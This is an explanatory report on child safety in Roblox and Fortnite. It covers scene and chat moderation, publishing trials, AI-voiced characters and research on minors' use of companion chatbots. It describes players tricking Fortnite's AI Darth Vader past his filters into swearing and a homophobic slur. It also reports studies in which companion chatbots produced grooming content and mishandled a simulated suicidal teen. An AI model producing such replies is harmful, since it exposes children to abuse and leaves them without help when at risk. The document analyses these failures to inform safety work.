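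Parts of a game that were approved separately can break the rules when combined. Roblox (2026) gives the example of two shirts, one with "FU" on the chest and the other with "CK" on the sleeve. Each shirt looks harmless on its own, but a player can wear one over the other. The platform handles up to 274 million avatar updates a day, too many for anyone to approve every outfit in advance.

Players can also draw a swastika in a drawing game or spell out a slur in building blocks. Emotes, the short animations that make an avatar dance or lie down, can look sexual when two avatars are positioned a certain way. The developer may have done nothing wrong in any of these cases. A dishonest developer, however, can write a script that opens a hidden room only after the reviewers have left.

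Roblox (2024) explained that a model trained only on 3D shapes would approve an avatar and a model trained only on text would approve the words beside it, even if the combination broke the rules. The company did not have a working solution until two years later.

In early 2026 Roblox introduced a system that checks scenes while people play. It assesses whether the avatars, text and 3D objects present at one moment together break a rule. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, said in Fox News' *Parents warned about child safety issues on Roblox after kidnapping case* that the system checks scenes from the user's point of view. If violations keep occurring on one server (a single running copy of a game, with its own group of players), the system shuts down that server and leaves the rest of the game open. The players' screens blur, and a message offers them a place on another server.

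At launch, the system could shut servers for only two kinds of scene, "Discrimination" and "Romance or sex", according to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026). The company planned to add other serious violations later. The two categories probably would not have covered a re-enactment of a school shooting, or a message on Nora's noticeboard asking children to add the writer on another app.

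### How accurate is scene moderation?

Before launch, Roblox ran the system in "shadow mode", according to Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?*. The system flagged servers without shutting them down, and human reviewers checked whether the flags were correct and looked for violations it had missed. Reviewers still measure false alarms every day. This is a sensible way to test such a system, but Roblox has given no figures for its precision (the share of flagged servers that broke the rules) or its recall (the share of violations it catches).

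It has published counts instead. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) puts the number of shutdowns at about 5,000 a day, and the announcement to developers gives a rate of 0.006% of daily servers. Together they imply a total of about 83 million servers a day:

5,000 ÷ 0.00006 ≈ 83 million

With so many servers, even a very low rate of false alarms would cause many wrongful shutdowns. If the system checked every server and mistakenly shut down one in every 100,000 harmless ones, it would wrongly shut down about 830 a day, or a sixth of all shutdowns.

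The 0.006% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. In many games players can't draw or build anything, so the system has little to find. One developer replied on Roblox's forum that the figure was "completely meaningless by itself" and that he cared only about games with player-made content. In March 2026 Roblox was still working to cover all playtime, so some servers in the total may have had no scene checks.

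Other developers worried that a player could sabotage a game by loading an offensive building to get the server shut down, then join another server and repeat it. Roblox replied that it monitors for unusual numbers of shutdowns, has people review them, and is working on ways to remove the individual offender. Until it can do so reliably, a shutdown interrupts the game for everyone on the server and may leave the offender free to do it again on another server.

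### What a player's report contains

Roblox depends on players to report what its systems miss. Reports used to rely mainly on chat logs, which were of little help when the offence was an outfit or a building. Now the game takes a screenshot as soon as a player opens a report. It also uses ray casting, which traces imaginary straight lines from the camera into the scene, to identify which player's avatar appears in each part of the picture, even in a crowd. The calculation takes 3.5 milliseconds on average.

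To report something other than an avatar, the player selects it in a temporary copy of the scene, and the report includes the object's identification number. About 19% of eligible reports include such a selection. The evidence comes from the reporter's device because the server may not have exactly what that player saw. A cheater could therefore fabricate this evidence, so Roblox compares it with other signals.

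*Roblox Eleva a Segurança com IA ‘Observadora’ e Moderação Espacial em 3D* (Rezende, 2026), published in August, describes a more powerful version, in which a report captures the last 20 seconds of the 3D scene and moderators can view it from any angle. Rezende wrote that the technology removes more than 19,000 avatars a day. Roblox's own July article gives 19,000 a *month* and lists recording a time sequence as a plan for later in the year. Roblox may have added the recording between the two articles, but the monthly figure is much more likely to be right because it comes from the company and refers to a specific period in March 2026.

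Rezende also says the automated system is tested 11,000 times a day, but doesn't give a pass rate. Roblox's *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026) reports that the company notifies players about 99% of the time when it acts on their reports. A notification counts toward this figure even if Roblox's decision was wrong.

### A trial run with older players

Since mid-2026, new Roblox games have had to go through a trial with age-checked players aged 16 and over before they can enter the Kids and Select catalogues. The creator must verify their age or identity, secure the account with two-factor authentication, and either hold a subscription or pay a refundable fee. Roblox then reviews the gameplay and the moderation reports from the trial. The game also needs plays from 100 different "highly engaged" players within 60 days. They must have an established account, enough time in the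 game and a recent purchase somewhere on Roblox, which together are expensive to fake with bots.

For Build games, the trial opens only the Select catalogue, for ages 9 to 15. The creator has to apply, and the application includes a content review.

The trial should catch problems that most players run into, such as an openly sexual room or a script that fills the screen with insults. Suppose a harmful scene appears in one play out of 20. The chance that it appears at least once in 100 plays is

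1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the scene appears in one play out of 200, the chance that it appears at least once during the required plays falls to 39%. Roblox originally required 500 plays, which would have raised that chance to 92%, but many developers complained that they could not reach the threshold. Even when the scene appears, a player has to report it or the moderation system has to recognise it.

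Some errors will get through however many older players take part, because the trial leaves out the younger children it is meant to protect. A 17-year-old who enjoys a horror game has no reason to report that it would terrify a nine-year-old. Some of the danger also begins only when younger children arrive. A stranger who wants to contact children has little reason to write on Nora's noticeboard while the youngest of them can't see it. In a forum thread, *Game Stuck at Ages 16+ Despite Meeting All Reach Requirements*, a developer of games for under-16s asks how such a game is supposed to attract enough older players to pass.

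A game can also change after the trial. The automated scans check each update, but Roblox's published rules do not mention repeating the trial. Roblox's *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that, as of July, a game needed 25 highly engaged players, down from 100, over 60 days to stay in the children's catalogues.

There are also several ways for children to play a game without the trial:

- Before publishing, a Build creator can send a private link to up to ten friends aged nine or over. They can play before the safety check at publication has happened.
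- Parents with linked accounts can approve individual games for their child, except those rated 18+.
- Qualified creators can pay a refundable 50,000 Robux (about $500 at typical prices) for an expedited review. Roblox (2026) set the fee at 100,000 when it introduced the option in June, with a review time of up to 48 hours. The review replaces the 100 plays, though the content standards are the same.

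The first route matters most for AI-generated games. Nora will send the link to her classmates, who may be the first people other than her to see what the model made. The damage is limited, because Build refuses some prompts and the link goes to ten friends rather than ten strangers. It would still be easy to run the safety check before creating the link.

It is unclear whether the trial has reduced the number of harmful games that reach children. Roblox reported a "significant reduction" in spam and rule-breaking games after it introduced an earlier set of publishing requirements in late 2025, but gave no numbers. It dropped one of those requirements, a minimum spend in Robux, because it saw signs that bad actors were trying to get round it.

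### Harmful games that got through

The best-known failures are "condo games", private rooms where players act out sex with their avatars. People built these games years before Build existed, and Fast Company and Rolling Stone investigated them in 2020 and 2021. Roblox usually removed the games quickly, but their makers expected this and used servers on the chat app Discord to tell members when a new one opened. Rolling Stone obtained applications to "work" in these communities and found that most members were under 15.

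Other games looked ordinary, and the harmful content came from players. Polygon reported that a woman who was checking what her five-year-old played joined *Public Bathroom Simulator*, where other players acted out a sexual assault on her avatar. In October 2024 the investment firm Hindenburg Research cited a similar game in an attack on Roblox. The firm was betting that the company's share price would fall, so it had a reason to choose the worst examples. Roblox replied that such critics highlighted rare incidents to get others to sell. As far as has been reported, neither case involved AI generation.

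In April 2025, the research company Revealing Reality tested the age limits by setting up accounts for invented users of several ages. With the ten-year-old's account, the researchers could enter sexually suggestive spaces, including a hotel and a public bathroom. This is the clearest evidence that games are mislabelled, because the platform had sorted these games by age and still admitted a user registered as ten. The researchers did not say that the games were made with AI.

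Recreations of mass shootings have also reappeared after removals. The Verge reported in 2021 that players could find recreations of the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Roblox. In April 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that tracks extremism, described a group called Active Shooter Studios that built Roblox maps of real massacres, including the school shootings at Columbine and Uvalde. In March 2026, news reports linked the perpetrator of that year's shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, to Roblox games that simulated violence, and Roblox removed related content. The Christchurch games predate Roblox's generative tools, and there is no sign that the later ones were made with AI.

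People made essentially all the documented harmful games, so it would be wrong to blame generative AI for them or to expect that banning Build would have prevented them. The AI used for moderation did fail, since at least the recent games had to pass automated scans before anyone could report them.

More harmful games could get through simply because generative AI adds games, even if the checks stay just as accurate. Suppose one new game in 1,000 is seriously harmful and the checks stop 95% of those. At Build's average of about 600 games a day, about 11 harmful games would get through each year. At a hypothetical 46,000 a day, about 840 would.

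The lack of known cases involving AI is also only weak evidence that Build is safe. The tool is only a few months old, and its games are closed to most children by default. A journalist or researcher who finds a harmful game usually can't tell from playing it whether a model wrote the code.

### What the removal figures leave out

Roblox has tightened its rules as well as its technology. In August 2025 it announced limits on unrated games and on games set in private spaces, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, or in adult ones, such as nightclubs, according to Roblox's *Weekly Recap* (2025). Only users with a verified age of 17 or over can now play social games set in private spaces. This rule is blunt, but it deals with the public-toilet problem better than scanning a game's objects could. The company acknowledges that no moderation system is perfect.

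Its main evidence that moderation works is the number of removals: about 5,000 servers a day and, following player reports, more than 19,000 avatars a month. These figures show that the systems are active, but not how much harm remains, because nobody knows how many violations there were in total. If shutdowns fell to 2,500 a day, players might be behaving better, or they might have learned what the model misses. The totals also count a server closed after ten seconds the same as one closed after an hour with thirty children on it.

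In a March 2026 complaint, Nebraska's attorney general alleges that Roblox misrepresented the size, training and success of its moderation (Nebraska Attorney General, 2026). Roblox could address much of the doubt about its moderation with data it probably already has. Reviewers could count the violations in a random sample of servers where players draw or build, then compare them with what the system flagged to estimate the share of violations it catches. For each harmful game it removes, Roblox could also publish how long the game was open and how many under-16s had played it.

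## AI characters that talk with players

A game with an AI character can pass every check before any of the character's lines exist. When a ten-year-old asks the receptionist at a game's animal hospital about her hamster, no reviewer has seen the answer she will get, so the safeguards that make it suitable for her age have to work within a second or two.

### From a player's voice to a reply

Fortnite has a well-documented system of this kind, which Epic calls "conversations" and offers to people who build islands. Suppose the animal hospital were a Fortnite island, and Nora asked the receptionist aloud whether her hamster was going to die.

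According to Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the system first turns a player's speech into text. Speech recognition generally makes more mistakes with children than with adults, and background noise, such as a television or a sibling talking, leads to more of them. Most of these mistakes produce a silly reply, but a few could matter, for example if a child says someone is hurting her and the software transcribes it as something else.

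The text goes to a language model together with a persona prompt, a set of hidden instructions in which the island's creator describes who the character is, what it knows and how it talks. Epic's examples include a grumpy cat who is sure that aliens abducted its owner. Creators can add as many facts as they like or limit replies to ten words. Epic advises them to repeat the essential points to help the model pick them up. Unlike ordinary code, which works without repetition, a persona prompt only makes some replies more likely than others. Because the player's words also reach the model as text, an unusual question can outweigh the creator's instructions.

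Epic Games has added "safety layers and filters on top of the model", and if a player talks about self-harm, the character is supposed to direct them to professional help. Such a filter may look for forbidden words or use a classifier to judge what a whole reply means. It has to finish before the character speaks, so each additional check may slow the conversation.

Adding more filters helps less than one might expect because different filters can miss the same bad replies. If three filters each miss one bad reply in 100 and their misses are independent, only one bad reply in a million gets past all three. But if they all miss the same oddly phrased replies, close to one in 100 still gets through.

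A synthetic voice then speaks the approved text, and it can mispronounce harmless words so that they sound offensive. In 2025 Epic added two AI-voiced characters to Brick Life, a mode of LEGO Fortnite. Players couldn't speak to them, but the characters reacted to gifts and dances. Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life* describes a clip from a few days later in which one of them, Noir, seems to swear. The game's official account explained that the line was "royal flush of funk" and that the voice had not pronounced the "n" properly.

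Finally, a character's reply can change the game, because the model can return a value, such as "mission complete", that a script acts on. In Epic's example, a player convinces a gatekeeper that they are worthy of a tournament, and the city gates open. If a player gets through by talking nonsense, no one is worse off. Characters that persuade players need more care. Epic demonstrated the technology with Mr. Buttons, a character whose only purpose was to talk players into pressing a large red button. The demonstration was playful, but the same design would be much more concerning if pressing the button bought something.

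### Darth Vader's first morning

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite's battle royale. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and speak to him by pressing a button. According to Epic's *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 generated his voice. The voice was that of James Earl Jones, who had played Vader in the films and died the year before. His family had approved its use.

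Vader had several layers of protection, most of which Epic described to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* on launch day:

- Gemini has its own safety settings, which the companies that use it can adjust.
- Epic gave the model instructions about what to avoid. People who looked through the game's code found bans on romantic and sexual language, politics, child exploitation and negative talk about bodies. Kotaku adds gambling and V-Bucks, Fortnite's currency.
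- Epic built filters to stop replies that broke its community rules or could harm players.
- If a player kept trying to make Vader break the rules, he left the squad, and that player could not recruit him again in the same session.
- Children needed a parent's permission. Disney, which owns Star Wars, gave the limit as age 13 or the country's digital age of consent, whichever is higher.
- Players could report anything he said.

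PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* reports that Vader went live at 7:00 a.m. US Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit got him to swear. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip of Vader using a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had fixed the swearing and that "this shouldn't happen again."

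Epic announced the fix after releasing it. In a statement reported by GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025), the company said it had released the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing in the game. The clip was already circulating at 8:30, so the fix must have been in place by about 9:00.

Epic said little about why the filters had failed. Vader's instructions reportedly told the character never to say or repeat an offensive word, but it did so while complaining about vulgarity. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Epic's explanation that the character was responding to the subject of the player's question when it used the slur. Epic issued a separate fix for the slur.

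Vader also led to a labour dispute. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, filed a legal complaint against Epic and Llama Productions, accusing them of replacing its members' work with AI voices without giving the union a chance to bargain.

### What a thirty-minute fix proves

Epic deserves credit for fixing the problem in half an hour, which is very fast. The harm was small, since the players in the clips were trying to make Vader misbehave and were delighted when he did. Judging by that morning, a talking character is a low-stakes use of AI, with minor errors that the company corrects almost at once.

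Epic's fixes were limited because they addressed particular outputs. If the first fix was in place by 9:00, the slur clip appeared after it, at about 9:10, although someone may have recorded the clip earlier. Kotaku reported that players kept finding ways to make Vader say slurs after Epic had patched the swearing. It also collected stranger lines, including "Your performance thus far suggests you are adopted." A list of forbidden words would not catch that sentence, which is harmless between friends who enjoy being insulted by a film villain but might be very hurtful to an adopted nine-year-old. To block it, a filter would have to account for what the words mean to the listener, and it probably has very little information about that person.

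Epic also had unusually good help in finding the errors. Vader was a single, world-famous character, and streamers and journalists were competing that day to catch his mistakes, so his first error was discovered almost immediately. If a character on an island with forty visitors gives a lonely child bad advice, anyone is unlikely to record it and share the clip.

Correction can be slow when a fault is trivial and embarrasses nobody. In July 2026, Epic Games listed a known problem with Red Ruin Joni, a Fortnite character who introduced herself by the wrong name. Creators couldn't correct her because Epic had locked her personality. Epic planned the fix for 20 August, three weeks after the release. Giving a wrong name low priority was sensible, but it means that the half-hour correction in May 2025 was an emergency response, which depends on someone first recognising the emergency.

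### Characters that any creator can build

Saxs Persson, Epic's executive vice president for Fortnite, told Peters in *A lot more AI characters are coming to Fortnite* that the Vader launch was a "learning experience." He said that Epic does its best on the first day, but that being ready to fix problems fast matters more. He also said that creators would get the same safety tools.

Those creators got their first version on 16 April 2026, when Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced conversations as an experiment. They could build and test characters but could not publish them until 30 July, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) and the accompanying release notes. Anyone playing Fortnite can now meet AI characters that Epic did not write.

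Creators can invent a character or choose from 36 that Epic supplies with voices and personalities. Professional actors made recordings for those voices and agreed to their use in voice models. Seventeen of the characters, including Joni, are locked, which makes them more predictable. Creators can completely rewrite the personalities of the rest.

The model behind the characters has changed since April, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced the replies. Epic's current documentation says the company uses language models that it hosts itself. A prompt that kept a character polite with one model may work less well with another, so a creator who tested a character in spring would be wise to test it again.

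Epic has added three rules specifically for these characters:

| Rule | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| 1.22.1 | A persona designed to give medical or mental health guidance |
| 1.22.2 | A persona that plays a date, a romantic partner or another intimate companion |
| 1.22.3 | Attempts to get round Epic's safety systems, including by the design of the persona |

Creators who break these rules risk penalties up to an account ban. The rules are good, but the first two govern what a creator intends to make, and a conversation also depends on what the player says. Nobody designed the hospital receptionist to give mental health guidance, but if Nora tells the receptionist that she cries every night, the character still has to reply, and only the model and its filters can make sure the reply is sensible. It is also unclear whether a character who plays a devoted best friend counts as an "intimate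 companion".

A stronger protection is that Epic clears the characters' memory after each round. The receptionist can ask how the hamster is doing ten minutes later in the same session, but won't remember Nora when she comes back. A creator could probably get round this in a limited way, by having a script save a few facts about a player and add them to the prompt next time.

Parents can allow or block voice and written communication with AI features in Epic's games. A child with a restricted "Cabined Account" cannot talk to the AI characters until a parent finishes setting up the account and gives permission. Players can report a character under "Conversational AI" in a menu.

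Reports matter more here than they did for Vader because Epic doesn't store the player's audio and receives a text log of a conversation only if the player reports the character. This is good for children's privacy, since it would be frightening for a company to have recordings of millions of children talking to imaginary friends. But it also means Epic can't search for failures that nobody reported. A player who hears a slur knows that something has gone wrong, but a child may not report a character that advised her to keep a secret from her parents, because she may think it was being kind.

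Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* describes a new page that shows creators what percentage of players talked to a character and how many times, on average, those players did so. Creators can use these statistics to see whether a character is popular, but the statistics could also tempt some to make it harder to leave. They don't include how often the filters were triggered, which would be at least as useful to a creator with young players.

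### Roblox's limit on long conversations

Roblox released a tool for AI dialogue in 2025. It runs open-source language models during play, and the developer writes the instructions, such as telling a village elder to speak in riddles. At first, only games rated Moderate or Restricted could use it. Roblox then extended it to all games and introduced a stricter rule for long conversations at the same time (*Text Generation API Beta*).

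Under that rule, a game with "extended" AI interactions needs a Restricted label, and only age-checked adults can open it. Memory is one of the things that can make an interaction extended. Roblox's *Generative AI* gives the example of a game that is mainly about something else and has one AI character, who can talk with players for only a few minutes. If the character can refer back to those talks when the player reloads the game, the game is for adults only. A children's game can therefore include a receptionist who talks briefly with Nora about her hamster, but if the receptionist can bring up the hamster the next day, Nora can't play the game until she is an adult, eight years from now.

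This is a sensible threshold, because memory is much of what makes a character a companion. But the label, like the other maturity labels, relies on the developer's own answers, and a reviewer who plays a game once is unlikely to discover that a character remembers people.

When a developer uses Roblox's own language models, Roblox checks the player's messages and the model's replies, and blocks replies that break its rules. It won't punish a player if the model gives a bad reply to an innocent question. Developers can use another company's model, but under Roblox's *Generative AI*, they are responsible for whatever that model produces, and they must still send the text through Roblox's chat system. Developers must also tell players that they are talking to AI.

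NetEase's role-playing game *Justice Mobile*, released in China in 2023, goes further towards lasting relationships between players and characters. Players can type anything they like to its language-model characters, and what they say can change how a character treats them. China limits children's gaming, usually to three hours a week, which also limits their time with these characters. Neither Roblox nor Fortnite has a comparable limit that applies everywhere.

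### What is known about minors and companions

Most of the research on young people concerns companion apps and general chatbots, not games. The best-known app is Character.AI. Its characters remember recent chats, can keep chosen facts permanently, and take voice calls, according to *Character.AI*, a guide for families from Hwb, the Welsh government's education service. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the characters.

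Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers that autumn what they used chatbots for, and only 16% said casual conversation and 12% said emotional support or advice. The 72% probably includes many teenagers who tried a character once for fun or counted an ordinary chatbot as a companion. Pew's 12%, which is about two and a half million American teenagers, is likely to be closer to the number who rely on AI emotionally.

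Among the companion users in the Common Sense survey, 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, and 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80% spent more time with real friends than with companions. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show whether companions make teenagers lonelier or whether teenagers who are already lonely are more likely to use them.

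Tests in which adults pose as teenagers give worse results. In 2025 the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative had adults use Character.AI through accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, they counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups want tighter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so the rate is not an estimate for the average user, but it is good evidence that the filters missed a lot of harmful content.

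A study in *JAMA Network Open*, also from 2025, is more informative because it compared different kinds of chatbot. Ryan Brewster and colleagues sent 25 chatbots messages from simulated adolescents in trouble, including one who was thinking about suicide. General assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time and companion chatbots about 22%. Companions may have done worse because their makers had invested less in safety, or because staying in character gets in the way of saying "call a doctor". The results are consistent with either explanation, but the second would be a particular concern for games, where the AI is meant to stay in character.

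Experiments with minors are rarer. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, two versions of a chatbot's replies to an everyday social problem. One version was warm and spoke like a friend, and the other made clear that it was not human. The children more often preferred the friendly version and rated it more trustworthy but no more helpful. On average, those who preferred it had more anxiety and poorer relationships with family and peers. The children read transcripts rather than talking to the chatbot, so the study measured first impressions, not dependence.

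The best evidence on longer-term use comes from adults. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, by text or by voice, for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a symptom of these problems rather than their cause. The results may not be the same for a ten-year-old.

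### How much of this applies to games

The findings about what language models say in character apply fairly directly to games. A model that plays a pirate can mishandle a frightened child for the same reasons as a model that plays a boyfriend, and can do so in a single reply. Game characters have some advantages, since they usually have a narrow job, keep their answers short, and can steer a conversation back to the game. Epic's self-harm filter directly addresses the worst case. Running a test like Brewster's on the characters in popular islands would show how well the filter works, without requiring access to children's conversations.

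The findings about attachment apply much less. Companion apps offer a private relationship that continues for weeks, with a character that remembers the user. A receptionist who forgets Nora at the end of each round offers very little of that, so the 72% and the 669 don't describe this case. But Nora still remembers the receptionist, and children get attached even to stuffed animals, which remember nothing. A child who plays every day could have hundreds of short conversations with the same voice. Kim's results also suggest that a warm, friendly style appeals to children from the first reply, and most of all to those who are already struggling. A creator who wants a higher engagement rate can get that style by adding a sentence to the persona prompt.

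Despite these risks, AI characters can benefit children. A child who reads poorly can ask a character for help aloud. A shy child can practise ordering food in a foreign language without being laughed at, although in Fortnite the only language available is English. In a 2022 experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues, 117 children aged three to six understood a story better when a conversational agent asked them questions about it, and the improvement was similar with a human partner. The agent used prepared questions, so the study doesn't prove that improvised dialogue is as effective.

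These benefits mostly come from short conversations with a clear purpose. They don't require long-term memory or a character that claims to have missed the child. One of Epic's sample personas, a comic instructor who teaches new players to build a fort, could be useful to a nine-year-old without storing anything about her after the round ends.

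## Filtering billions of chat messages

Every message that one player types to another on Roblox goes through a filter before anyone else can read it, just as an AI character's reply does. Players send far more messages than AI characters do. Roblox (2025) reported an average of 6.1 billion a day, or about 62 per daily user at the time, compared with the 2.5 billion it reported in April 2024. The number may be lower now. According to Outlook Respawn, Roblox has acknowledged that its age checks reduced communication on the platform at first.

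Roblox can check all of this text because it does not encrypt chat. It told Ofcom that players can't send each other pictures or videos, so the filter only has to check text.

### From the keyboard to the screen

Suppose Nora makes a friend in the waiting room of the animal hospital and types her mother's phone number so they can talk later. The message first goes to a filter on Roblox's servers, which has three parts, according to the company's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). The first is a set of fixed rules, which Roblox can extend within minutes when a news event produces something new to block. The second is a group of small, specialised models that are good at narrow tasks but bad at reasoning. The third is a set of very large models, which can take more context into account and since March 2026 have handled the messages that the small models can't classify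 confidently. Roblox can't send every message to the large models because they are too slow for live chat and tend to flag messages that break no rules.

One of the specialised models, the PII Classifier, looks for personally identifiable information such as phone numbers, addresses and usernames on other apps. It also looks for requests for this information. ROOST, which distributes open-source safety tools, points out that such requests can matter to a safety team even if they contain no personal data. Roblox (2025) blocks all the personal information it detects by default and relaxes the rule only for adults and for teenagers who have verified each other as trusted contacts.

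Nora's friend therefore sees a row of # signs. If Nora had sworn instead, the system might have rewritten her message. Since March, Roblox has used AI to replace swearing in game chat with milder words, and it notifies everyone in the conversation when this happens. The original message still counts as a violation. Roblox hopes to stop using the # signs entirely one day, though it is hard to see how rewording could work for phone numbers.

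A player who breaks the rules gets an on-screen warning, and repeated violations lead to time-outs, suspensions and eventually the loss of the account. In Roblox's experiments, warnings and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from players' reports by 6%. These effects are modest but easy to achieve, and many of the children probably didn't know the rule they broke. Roblox says that suspensions reduce repeat offences for up to three weeks.

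Human moderators mostly step in after a message has been delivered or blocked. Roblox has said they are always involved in cases concerning child endangerment or extremism. A separate system, Sentinel, searches longer stretches of conversation for signs of grooming.

The moderators' decisions also help train the next version of the filter. If a player wins an appeal, the message becomes a training example. Messages with new slang that the filter let through also become training examples when players report them, according to Roblox (2026).

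### Why live chat leaves so little time

A Build game can wait for review, but a chat message such as "behind you" is useless after five seconds. The PII Classifier processes 90% of requests in less than a tenth of a second, and it has to handle an average of about 70,000 messages per second. If people spent five seconds reviewing each message, about 350,000 of them would have to be working at any given moment. Roblox likewise estimates that it would need hundreds of thousands of moderators for chat alone.

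Roblox also has to catch a harmful chat message before anyone reads it. On many platforms, moderators can delete a harmful post an hour later and spare most of its audience. Roblox's *California AB 587 Transparency Report* for the third quarter of 2023 explains that chat can't be removed afterwards because it has already disappeared. Once Nora has read a message, the company can punish the sender, but it can't undo her reading it or anything she did as a result.

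Voice chat is harder still to filter, because Roblox doesn't hold speech back while a model checks it. The voice classifier scores segments of up to 15 seconds and reaches its decision within about 15 seconds. By then the other players have heard the words, so the system can only warn or suspend the speaker. Roblox wrote in July 2025 that the latest version's recall was 92% higher than the first version's. This is a relative improvement, so it could mean a rise from 50% to 96% or from 20% to 38%.

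The voice system also seems to have wrongly punished players more often than the text system. In the California figures, players won 15% of their appeals against voice chat penalties but only 2.3% of those against text chat penalties. These figures are three years old, and the classifier has improved since. Nora, who is ten, is too young to use voice chat anyway.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

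Judging a filter like this requires knowing its recall (the share of harmful messages it catches), its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and the base rate (the share of all checked messages that are harmful). A company can trade precision for recall by changing the threshold for flagging a message, but it has little control over the base rate, which often matters most.

Suppose users send 6 billion messages a day and one in a million is dangerous, such as an adult's attempt to arrange a meeting with a child. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of the dangerous messages (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

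Dangerous messages: 6,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 6,000

Caught: 6,000 × 0.9 = 5,400

Missed: 6,000 − 5,400 = 600

Harmless messages flagged: about 6,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 6,000,000

Precision: 5,400 ÷ (5,400 + 6,000,000) ≈ 0.09%

The detector classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly, yet fewer than one in a thousand of its flags is right. Harmless messages outnumber real cases by a million to one, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are real cases.

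Reviewing all 6 million flags at 30 seconds each would take 50,000 hours a day, more than twice what Roblox's roughly 3,000 moderators could manage in eight-hour shifts. The table shows what happens if engineers change the detector.

| Detector | Dangerous messages missed per day | Harmless messages flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 600 | 6 million | 0.09% |
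| More cautious: 99% recall, 1% false alarms | 60 | 60 million | 0.01% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 600 | 600,000 | 0.9% |
| Original detector plus a second check | 870 | 6,000 | 46% |

The second check in the last row is a slower model that processes only the messages the original detector flagged. It confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless ones. This leaves few enough messages for people to read, but misses 270 more cases. The calculation is too optimistic, because the harmless messages that the original detector flagged are likely to be the confusing ones, so a real second model would wrongly confirm more than 0.1% of them.

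How much precision a platform needs depends on what it does with flagged messages. If it only masks them, 6 million mistakes a day among 6 billion messages may be acceptable in order to stop 5,400 dangerous ones. The same model would be far too unreliable for suspending senders, because it would suspend millions of innocent children a day.

Roblox reports that its PII Classifier has a recall of 98% for English at a false alarm rate of 1%, measured on messages from the platform that safety experts had labelled. People share personal details far more often than they arrange to meet children, which raises the share of flags that are correct. If one message in 200 contained or asked for personal information, about one flag in three would be correct. But with 6 billion messages a day, a 1% rate would still produce about 60 million false alarms. The rate in daily use may well be lower, since test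 sets tend to contain more difficult cases than ordinary chat.

These figures also go out of date. In 2025 the detector scored 94% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. When Roblox released a second version, it tested both versions on a refreshed set of conversations, and the original scored 63% and the new one 91%. Part of the gap arises because only the new version reads what other players have said around a message. The rest may be due to changes in how people write or to a harder test. In any of these cases, the 98% figure a parent could read in November 2025 was a less reliable guide to the following year than it seemed.

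### Two million messages from four games

All of these results come from the company that built the filter. In May 2026, researchers at two Arizona universities published an independent test. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026) examined what was still visible in public chat after filtering.

Roblox offers outsiders no way to download chat, so the researchers recorded it on video. They joined public servers of four popular games, *Brookhaven RP*, *Adopt Me!*, *Royale High* and *Berry Avenue RP*, in versions for players aged 9 and over and 13 and over. A program kept their avatars active and reconnected every hour to sample different servers. They recorded 336 hours of the chat window in 2024 and 2025 and used software to extract the text. To check the software, they transcribed two hours of video by hand and found that it had recovered 92% of the messages,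 with very few mistakes in the wording.

The result was 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%. The share ranged from about 3% in *Adopt Me!* to more than 6% in *Berry Avenue RP*.

The researchers could not read two million messages closely, so they divided them into blocks of 50, which they call conversations, and used a language model to decide which blocks were worth reading. They first labelled 2,000 blocks themselves and tested several models against those labels. The best was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers ran it on their own computers so that children's chat would not go to another company.

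The model labelled 5,208 blocks as unsafe with high confidence. The researchers sorted these by type of harm and read samples from each type until they stopped finding new patterns. They reviewed 440 conversations and confirmed that 322 (73%) contained unsafe content that the filter had missed.

| Type of content | Confirmed unsafe | Rejected on review |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 54 | 26 |
| Bullying and harassment | 51 | 9 |
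| Threats and violence | 49 | 11 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 41 |
| Moving to another platform | 37 | 3 |
| Profanity | 32 | 8 |
| Hate speech | 29 | 11 |
| Requests for personal information | 17 | 3 |
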